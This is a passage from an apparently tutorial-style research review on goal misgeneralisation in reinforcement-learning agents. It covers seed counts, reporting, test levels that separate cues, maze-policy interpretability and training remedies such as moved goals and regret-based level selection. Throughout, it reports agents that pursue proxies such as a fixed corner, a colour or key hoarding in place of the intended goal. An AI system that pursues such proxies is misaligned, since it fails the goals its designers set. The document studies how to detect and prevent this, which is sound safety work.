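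Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, so that an agent never had to pass over one object to reach the other. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to use 100 seeds per experiment. The seed determined the network's initial weights and its training levels. Every agent then played the same 1,000 unseen levels for each pair of objects.

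In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others preferred the gem. Most agents in both tests reached an object about as quickly as before, so they had kept their skill and differed in what they pursued. When the line was blue, however, some agents lost their skill.

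The researchers think the cause is how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong in the red and green grids and absent from the blue one, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either of the first two and earn the same reward. On a black background, an agent that relies on green can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, but it would depend on which grid the agent happened to use.

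To check this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had each choose between a green line and a red line. This choice indicated which grid the agent relied on. They then compared it with the agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This supports the explanation, but the researchers had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

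The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one of the three grids shows the line. They expected no goal misgeneralisation because the agents had no arbitrary choice of grid to make. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which also remains unexplained.

The researchers saw rare behaviour only in a larger group of 512 agents. They trained these agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than it would have by moving at random whenever both objects were lines in a single primary colour.

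With 1,000 test levels per pair, a strong preference is not a chance result of the test. However, the researchers found these agents by searching through 22 measurements of each of the 512 agents, and such a wide search will nearly always find something unusual. The frequency is also very uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 1.1%.

These agents chose between colours and shapes, so we can't infer from the proportions how many lava-crossing agents would go to the old corner. The proportions do show that a single agent can be a poor guide to what a training procedure produces. Brown and Young also trained each of their agents with only one seed. A tester could go further than Ramanauskas and Şimşek in the lava crossing by using separate seeds for the initial weights and the levels, and varying each independently.

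### How many seeds to train

The number of seeds depends on how rare an outcome the tester wants to detect. If a training method produces some outcome with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ seeds all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose one agent in ten seeks the old corner. A tester who trains five agents has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of seeing none that do. The same calculation gives:

| How often the outcome occurs | Missed by 5 seeds | Missed by 10 | Missed by 30 | Missed by 100 | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
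|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 1,533 |

About 30 seeds are therefore enough to find most outcomes that affect a tenth of agents. Even 100 seeds would probably miss the odd agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found once in 512. By the same arithmetic, a tester who trains 29 agents has a 95% chance of getting at least one from the worst 10% that the method would produce.

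Published advice on how many seeds to run differs, partly because the sources address different questions. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how quickly the 95% interval for the mean score narrowed with more seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. *CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though it uses ten for its main results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* considers five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and finds that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

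Five seeds may give a usable average when agents behave similarly. In a moved-goal test, however, agents can easily split into two groups with opposite behaviour, so the stricter advice seems right there.

Comparing two training methods is a different problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

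seeds per method, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between one agent from each. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, this came to 3 seeds for a gap of 20 percentage points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points.

The gap between the CNN and the larger SiT in the lava crossing is much bigger. If it reflects the true averages, five seeds of each would probably confirm it, even in the worst case where every agent either always succeeds or always fails. In that case the variances would be 0.07 and 0.18, and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25/0.63² ≈ 5. The calculation is rough with so few seeds, but ten training runs should be enough for a useful repeat of the experiment. Finding out how many CNN agents go to the old corner would take more runs.

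Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number required. The variance of the difference between methods A and B is

$$V = \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing helps when this correlation is positive and makes no difference when it is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.4 and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance and so halves the number of seeds.

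The correlation between the two networks' results may be close to zero when their designs differ, because the same seed can give them the same levels but not the same initial weights. Reveron-Fonseca's two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If their results were unrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points, and the published interval implies about 12.2. Pairing by seed therefore seems to have gained almost nothing there. It takes no extra effort, so a tester may as well do it, but shouldn't count on needing fewer seeds.

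Training time usually limits how many agents a tester can train. At 40 minutes per run, 100 agents take about 67 hours on one graphics processor. At 40 hours per run, as in the original maze, they would take 4,000 hours. Training 30 agents on a smaller grid may be more informative than training three on a richer one.

### How to report the results

The most useful figure plots one point per seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot each agent's preference against its average episode length, which makes skilled agents with different goals easy to spot. For the lava crossing, one axis could show the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the moved green square first, and the other the share in which it reaches the old corner first. An agent that goes to the green square would be high on the first axis, an agent that goes to the corner would be high on the second, and an agent that has lost its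 skill would be near zero on both.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) suggests a related plot called a score distribution, which shows the fraction of runs that did better than each possible score. For the mixed group above, the curve would fall from 100% to 70% at a return of about 0.09, stay flat, and drop to zero at about 0.95. The long flat stretch would make it easy to see that the group contains two kinds of agent.

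Next, the tester can count the seeds in each outcome class. Here is an invented result for 30 agents:

| Usual behaviour with the moved goal | Agents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the old corner | 21 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Goes to the green square | 6 | 20% | 10–37% |
| Reaches neither | 3 | 10% | 3–26% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula for proportions, which still works when the count is zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it for 50 seeds, where an outcome that never occurs has an interval from 0% to 7.1%. With five seeds, the upper end would be 43%, so seeing no corner-seeking in five agents rules out very little.

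Each agent should be tested on enough episodes for its class to be stable. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, based on two consecutive tests above a threshold. Repeating the tests with the same weights changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in the verdict. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful seeds would have taken 93 seeds, or 46 with three evaluations each. Extra episodes help a lot with verdicts like this, unlike with average scores. The tester should also publish each agent's underlying percentages, so that readers can see which agents were close to a threshold.

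The tester can bootstrap an interval around the average return by drawing $n$ agents at random from the $n$ that were trained, allowing repeats, and calculating their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. The tester has to resample whole agents because each set of 200 episodes comes from one network. For the mixed group, resampling the ten agents gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.95, while resampling the 2,000 episodes as if they were independent gives 0.67 to 0.71, which is far too narrow.

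The bootstrap can't make up for too few agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs, even when they pooled results from 26 Atari games. They consider it even less useful for a single task with few runs, because it treats the trained agents as representative of all the agents that could have been trained. Suppose 70% of those possible agents are nearly perfect and the rest fail. There is a 17% chance that five seeds will all produce good agents, and the bootstrap interval would then have almost no width despite the 30% failure rate.

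Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging. It works well for summarising many games, where a few extreme scores can distort the ordinary mean. In a test for goal misgeneralisation, though, the extreme agents may be the main finding. Dropping the two highest and two lowest agents from the mixed group would raise its average from 0.69 to 0.81 and hide most of the failures.

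All agents should play the same test levels, so that differences in difficulty can't be mistaken for differences between agents. The tester should also decide beforehand which saved version of each agent to test. In the temporal-causal study, the return of agents trained with deep Q-learning kept changing late in training. Its typical standard deviation over the last 20 saved versions was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task, so the study averaged over the last few versions. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had reported the best score reached at any point in training, which inflated the results by more than the real difference between methods. They urge researchers to publish the results of every run so others can redo the analysis.

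Testing across many seeds can show that a difference is real without revealing its cause. Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory beat the memory-free one by 25 percentage points, coming out ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. But when a memory-free network of the same size also received the number of steps taken so far, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps. Most of the advantage had come from tracking elapsed time, which matters because the reward falls with every step.

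## Finding out which cue the agent follows

An agent that keeps going to the empty corner could be following any of several cues, because in training they all led to the same cell. In the lava crossing, the bottom-right corner is at a fixed place in the picture, lies to the right of and below the start, has walls on two sides, and contains the only green object and the only coloured square.

### A test level for each cue

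In the usual room, it is hard to tell whether the agent is heading for a place or following a direction, because no cell lies further right or further down than (7, 7). To create space beyond that corner, the tester can, for example, train the agent in 9 × 9 rooms drawn inside a larger picture, with solid wall filling the rest, and then open some of that wall for the test. The picture stays the same size, which matters for a network that flattens its feature maps.

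Each level below still has one river for the agent to cross. In the first three, the green square is in the top-right corner.

| Cue | Test level | What only an agent following this cue would do |
|---|---|---|
| A place: the cell (7, 7) | Extend the room four cells to the right and four down | Stop at (7, 7), which is now in the open |
| A direction: right and down | The extended room, with two wall blocks forming a nook beside the agent's usual route | Pass the nook and the old corner and go on to (11, 11) |
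| Nearby walls: to the right and below | The original room with the same nook | Turn aside into the nook |
| Colour: green | A green ball and a red square beyond the river, with the old corner empty | Go to the ball |
| Shape: a square | The same level | Go to the red square |

The nook has walls to its right and below it, like the old corner. It has to be off the agent's usual route, because an agent that simply goes right and down could get stuck in it by accident. The ball and the square should swap places between levels, so that a preference for one position doesn't look like a preference for an object. MiniGrid doesn't let an agent step onto a ball, so reaching a neighbouring cell should count as reaching the ball.

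LavaCrossing has no inner walls in training, so a nook may confuse the agent whichever cue it follows. The tester can check this by running the nook levels with the green square in its usual corner. Mazes are better for this test because agents trained in them have seen many nooks.

### The corner maze and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to that corner. This test distinguishes the cheese from its usual position as a cue, but it doesn't show how the network represents that position. The agent always started in the bottom-left corner, so "go to the top-right corner" and "keep going up and right" would lead to similar routes. The mazes also varied in size, with padding around the smaller ones, so the corner was not always in the same part of the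 picture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use similar mazes of a fixed size, so the corner is always in the same part of the picture.

For their second maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random in each training maze so that the agent could not use position as a cue. When the trained agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (95% interval about 81% to 94%). These trials exclude mazes where it had to pass over the line to reach the gem. The result counts as goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things.

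### A wall the agent can pass through

In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues made this wall passable, the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases, which suggests that it was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

They compared this with the critic's output, which comes from the same network. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, uses an actor, which gives the probability of each move, and a critic, which estimates how much return the agent can still expect. The algorithm encourages moves that turn out better than this estimate. After training, only the actor controls the agent.

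Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been pursuing the positions the critic rated highest, the agent would have stayed there or come back. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall.

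The actor and critic may differ here because they have different jobs. Moving right is nearly always correct in CoinRun, so the actor can choose actions with little information about how far away the end is. The critic's value estimate depends on that distance, because a later reward is worth less. With the discount used here, a 10-point coin is worth 9.9 points from 10 steps away and 9.0 from 100 steps away, and the risk of dying on the way lowers the second figure further. The wall is useful for estimating value because it is a good sign that the coin is close.

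Later evidence supports this explanation. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each kept about Procgen games, the family that includes CoinRun. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's held 35% more. The actor's network also held more information about which action the agent had taken, while the critic's held less. These experiments did not test for wrong goals. The CoinRun actor and critic shared most of their network, so they could differ only in how their final layers used the same features.

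The actor's result of 114 out of 114 is less certain than it looks. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stop at the wall. Even an agent that had been heading for the wall might have kept moving right after reaching it, because that was the move it had practised most. Starting the agent on the far side of the wall would be a stronger test. An agent heading for the wall should then turn back, provided it can run left.

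For a lava-crossing agent with a critic, a tester could map the critic's value estimates across the room. A peak at the old corner would show that the critic had learned to assign it a high value, but the agent might still go somewhere else.

### Why a proxy might win

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to follow a proxy instead of the goal when the proxy is easier to learn. They think this can happen because the proxy depends on features that are simpler or that the network's design favours, or because it is denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often.

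Langosco and colleagues' example of a denser proxy is an agent that hoarded keys although only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. But density may not be why the agent hoarded keys. Keys were scarce in training and each one opened a chest, so collecting all of them was the right strategy. The researchers did not test density separately, which would require changing how often the agent finds keys without changing how useful each key is.

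*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports that maze agents always learned a location instead of a feature of the goal, regardless of the training method. It suggests three possible reasons but doesn't test them: a position may be simpler to learn, the goal may not stand out, or the input may make position more prominent.

Simplicity has had a more direct test. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. Roughly, it is low when many nearby settings of the network's weights give almost the same performance. Their theory describes an idealised learner that, after $n$ episodes, favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

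$$nG + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $G$ is the policy's regret, the gap between its return and the best achievable return, and $\lambda$ is its complexity. The formula omits smaller terms. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner starts with simple policies and moves to more complex ones as evidence accumulates. As an invented example, suppose a policy that goes to the cheese has 0.1 less regret than one that goes to the corner, but 40 more complexity. The learner then switches to the cheese when $n/\log n$ passes 40/0.1 = 400, after about 3,200 episodes.

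If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have the same regret, so the first term is the same for both. The formula therefore ranks the simpler policy higher however long training lasts, although real training may not behave like the idealised learner.

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change and the estimated complexity rose. In this grid, the agent followed a direction first, then a place, then the object, as the simplicity explanation predicts. The experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done if the cheese had never left the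 corner.

There is better evidence that the network's biases matter. In the lava crossing, changing only the network changed where the agent ended up after the goal moved. That result doesn't show which features a given network favours, which Brown and Young set out to measure for colours and shapes.

### Measuring preferences for colours and shapes

Brown and Young used 8 × 8 mazes with the agent and the goal in random places, so position could not serve as a proxy. Each goal was black, red or blue and was shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent on every red or black object in turn, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total.

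The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score like a chess player's Elo rating, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two such objects in training. But these predictions relied on the agent's other choices, so a tester who knew only its training history could not match their accuracy.

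Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. A cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one.

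#### A worked update

To predict preferences from training, Brown and Young built a model that gives each colour and shape a value. An object's value is the sum of the two. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the model's probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.

Training on a goal brings its value $v_g$ to a fixed level $1/\tau$. If the goal has colour $i$ and shape $j$, the value of any feature $f$ changes by

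$$\Delta u_f = \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{K_{ii}+K_{jj}+2K_{ij}}\,(K_{fi}+K_{fj}).$$

This is their equation rewritten for single features. $K$ is a table of numbers fitted to the agents' choices. $K_{ii}$ measures how readily feature $i$ gains value, and $K_{ij}$ measures how much training on one feature affects the other.

Take a new agent that trains on a red cross. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43. Red starts at −1.11 and the cross shape at −0.27, so a red cross is worth −1.38 and has to gain about 2.82. The table gives 4.52 for red, 8.88 for cross and −0.41 for the two together, which makes the denominator 12.57. The gains are

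$$\text{red: } \frac{2.82}{12.57}(4.52-0.41)\approx 0.92, \qquad \text{cross: } \frac{2.82}{12.57}(8.88-0.41)\approx 1.90.$$

The cross shape gains about twice as much as the colour. If this agent chooses between a blue cross and a red plus, the model predicts that it will reach the blue cross first 57% of the time, the red plus first 12% of the time, and neither in the remaining episodes.

The same calculation shows how training on an earlier goal can limit what the agent learns about a new one. Suppose the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Red gains so much value in the first stage that a red cross is already worth −0.04 before the second begins. Less value remains to be gained, so the cross shape ends at 0.28 instead of the 1.63 it reaches without the earlier training. Old preferences persist because features outside the new goal change only through the smaller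 off-diagonal numbers in $K$.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters and covers 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It correctly identified the preferred object 87.7% of the time when it predicted all three outcomes (reaching one object, the other or neither), and 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes where the agent reached neither. Both figures are for agents the researchers used to fit the model, but its average error was almost as low for agents they held back. The error rose by about a third when they left the first training stage out of the model, and barely rose when they left out only the order of the stages.

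Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed and used one convolutional design, one algorithm and one kind of maze. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for the single seed. This is reasonable for the averages, but any one agent's preferences might change if they retrained it. The table $K$ probably reflects their network and drawings, so a tester would need to fit a new table for a lava agent.

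### Reconciling colour with shape

The yellow gem result seems to show that colour outweighs shape, while Brown and Young's averages show the reverse. This is partly because their averages hide exceptions. Their agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The fitted table also gives red a higher value (4.5) than diamond (3.5). Whether an agent favours shape over colour therefore depends on the particular shape and colour. A thin diagonal line may also be a weak shape cue, though Brown and Young didn't test one.

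The images also differed. Shrinking the picture often made the line invisible to Langosco and colleagues' agent. Brown and Young drew each cell 16 pixels wide, so their shapes were much easier to tell apart.

Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most of the agents Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained with clearly visible shapes still preferred the gem. The researchers attribute this preference largely to the colour channel each agent relied on. A yellow gem also keeps all of the original goal's colour, while a red line keeps only part of it.

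Neither result supports a general rule about whether networks rely more on colour or shape. To find out which one a lava agent follows, a tester should first check that the shapes are still recognisable after the program shrinks the picture, then train agents on goals with several different colours and shapes.

### Looking inside a maze agent

Behavioural tests show where an agent goes but not how its network uses the cues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. The agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

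These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and then split at what the researchers call a decision square. The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes, then excluded mazes where the routes didn't split or where the cheese was in the region used for it in training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. The cheese was never on the direct route to the corner in these mazes, so the agent must have been following the cheese in many of them.

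The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner and when the decision square was close to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A statistical model using all three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point.

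An agent taking the best route would not need the straight-line distance to the cheese, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues tentatively suggest that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent even when the path is long. Their check on 13 networks with training regions of different sizes is another reason for caution. Being closer in steps, or closer to the corner, made reaching the cheese more likely in all 13 networks, but straight-line closeness did so in only nine. The two networks with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, never went for cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner.

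#### Changing the network's activity

The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates for a given picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values near the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices, largely through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

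Next they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at a chosen point in one of the 11 channels. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

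In a third experiment, they took the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose path reached further into the top right. Adding that vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away.

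Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing one of the agent's goals. The evidence fits a more modest description at least as well, that the channels pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. We would expect both results if the subtraction stops the network from detecting the cheese, so they don't show that it reduces a separate preference for cheese.

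A broader check gave weaker results. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese position matched and 1.26% when it didn't. The researchers point out that such an average can hide large changes at a few important squares. They had also picked the channels by eye and studied only one network in detail.

Even so, the experiments show that this agent's network detects cheese in unfamiliar places and that the position of the cheese affects its moves, so the agent doesn't fail simply because it misses or ignores the cheese. When it goes to the corner instead, the corner seems to influence it more than the cheese does. The later claim that maze agents always learn a location needs qualifying, because this agent followed both cues. The agent that Elliott and colleagues trained went through a similar stage, in which it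 headed for the top-left region but collected cheese on the way.

A tester can look for such a mixture in a lava-crossing agent without examining the network's internals. The test program can place the agent on each free cell in turn and record its move probabilities, first with the green square in one corner and then with it in another. If each cell's probabilities stay the same when the square moves, the square's position doesn't affect the agent's moves. If they change only in cells near the square, the agent may follow the square at close range and the old corner from further away.

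## Changing the training so that the agent follows the goal

If an agent goes to a corner because the goal was always there in training, the most direct remedy is to train it on some levels where the goal is elsewhere. An agent that looks for the goal then earns more reward than one that goes to the corner. The number of these levels needed depends on the environment, and a designer may not know which ones to add.

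### Varying the goal's position

Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position in two games. In the maze game, they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 (the fixed corner) to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy for the goal until the region was quite large.

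The researchers found this somewhat surprising. With a region five cells wide, the cheese is not in the exact corner in most training levels, so an agent that walked to the corner and waited would do badly. But an agent could go to the top-right region first and then look for the cheese. A ten-step detour reduces the return by only about 1%, because the discount is 0.1% per step. Training therefore does little to make the agent respond to cheese on the other side of the maze.

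In CoinRun, the researchers put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often, and higher percentages helped further. These levels were rare, but an agent that missed the coin in one of them lost the whole reward.

Shah and colleagues found that a narrow range of positions can be enough in CoinRun. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. The two games differ in too many ways to say why a narrow range worked in CoinRun but not in the maze.

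In the lava crossing, a designer can place the green square in a random free cell in some training levels, after checking that a path leads there. This also trains the convolutional network's weights for green in other parts of the room.

### Why a few moved goals may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In their first theorem, they prove that this policy could pursue the proxy goal on every level if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

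The proof adds up what such a policy loses. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition, and on distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0+\alpha\times 1=\alpha\le\varepsilon.$$

If a share $\beta$ of the test levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average loss in the test is more than $\beta C$.

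Suppose the green square is in the top-right corner in 100 of 10,000 lava-crossing levels and in the bottom-right corner in the rest, and a good crossing earns 0.96. An agent that always goes to the bottom-right corner earns 0.96 on 9,900 levels and nothing on the other 100, if it never reaches the square by accident. Its average is 0.9504, only 0.0096 below the best. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it could stop at this agent, which would earn nothing in a test where every goal has moved. With 500 moved goals, the agent's average would be 0.912, which is too low for training to stop.

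A proxy-seeking agent can also pass when $\alpha$ is somewhat larger than $\varepsilon$, because passing depends on $\alpha$ multiplied by the agent's average loss on the distinguishing levels. With one river and random goals, the agent succeeds by accident in 29% of episodes, which reduces its average loss on these levels to about 0.68, so it passes when $\alpha$ is below about $1.5\varepsilon$. The maze with a small cheese region is a more extreme case, because it has many distinguishing levels but an agent that searches near the corner has only a tiny loss on each.

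When an agent is poorly trained, a proxy can match its average even if more of the goals are moved. The convolutional network that Weissenbacher and colleagues trained averaged 0.69 on levels with two rivers, about 0.26 below a good crossing. An agent that crossed perfectly but always went to the old corner could match that average with more than a quarter of the goals moved. Making the agent better at crossing lava should therefore also make the moved-goal levels more effective.

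The theorem shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can pass. Whether training finds one is a matter for experiment.

### How many moved goals the mazes needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this test in three mazes, which the agent saw as a 15 × 15 grid including the border wall. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

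In the corner maze, the cheese was in the top-left corner except in a share $\alpha$ of levels, where it could be anywhere. In the dish maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish in a random place, but in a share $\alpha$ of levels the two were apart. Only the cheese earned a reward, but reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. In Keys and Chests, most levels had three keys and ten chests, and a share $\alpha$ had ten keys and three chests.

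They first used domain randomisation, which draws training levels from one fixed random distribution. In the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy when fewer than about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, the threshold was about 1%. Designers can use these thresholds and the 2% that worked in CoinRun as a range to try, but they can't assume that any of these figures is safe for a new environment.

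In the corner maze, the agent needed a surprisingly large number of examples with randomly placed cheese. Training ran for 200 million steps, in cycles where 256 copies of the maze each ran for 128 steps. If each copy got a new level every cycle, the agent saw about 1.56 million levels. When 1% of the levels, or about 15,600, had the cheese placed at random, the agent still went to the corner.

In the dish maze, the researchers showed the agent the cheese on one layer of the input grid and repeated the dish, which was the proxy, on six. When they put the dish on only one layer, domain randomisation became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra layers made the proxy more prominent and domain randomisation much more likely to fail, although they gave the agent no new information.

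Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of the dish maze training levels were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring a policy closer to the best possible return. With fewer distinguishing levels the gains were small, and even after 1,500 million steps agents did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

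### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows that the agent treats the corner as a proxy for the goal can move the goal in more levels. Regret-based training is meant for designers who don't know the proxy, because it finds levels where the agent does much worse than it could. It still needs a program that can produce levels where the proxy and the goal differ, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

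For a lava-crossing agent that always goes to the bottom-right corner, the regret (the best achievable return minus the agent's own) might be:

| Position of the green square | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right corner | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Top-right corner, with a path | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Top-right corner, cut off by lava | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that picks levels with high regret will choose those in the second row, but one that picks levels where the agent scores badly could equally choose those in the third row, which can't teach the agent anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing levels by low return in the corner maze. In most runs, walls cut the cheese off in about 80% of the stored levels, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

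The ideal version of regret-based training looks for a policy whose regret is small even on the worst possible mixture of levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ on the mixture $\Lambda$. The second theorem says that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the test, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mixture.

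An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ also has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the test levels. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this condition rules out the corner-seeking agent in the table, whose regret is 0.96 on some levels.

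*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a related guarantee. If neither the agent nor the level-choosing program can do better by changing its own strategy, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

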